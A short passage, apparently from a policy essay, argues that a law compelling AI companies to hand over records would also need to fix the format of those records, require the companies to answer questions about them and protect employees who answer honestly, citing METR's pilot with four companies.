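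The law can compel a company to hand over documents more easily than it can make its staff helpful. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its pilot for putting substantial effort into a process that had no template. Under a legal order, a company's lawyers might supply every required spreadsheet without anyone explaining what the columns mean. A workable law would therefore have to specify the format of the records, require the company to answer questions about them, and protect employees who answer honestly.
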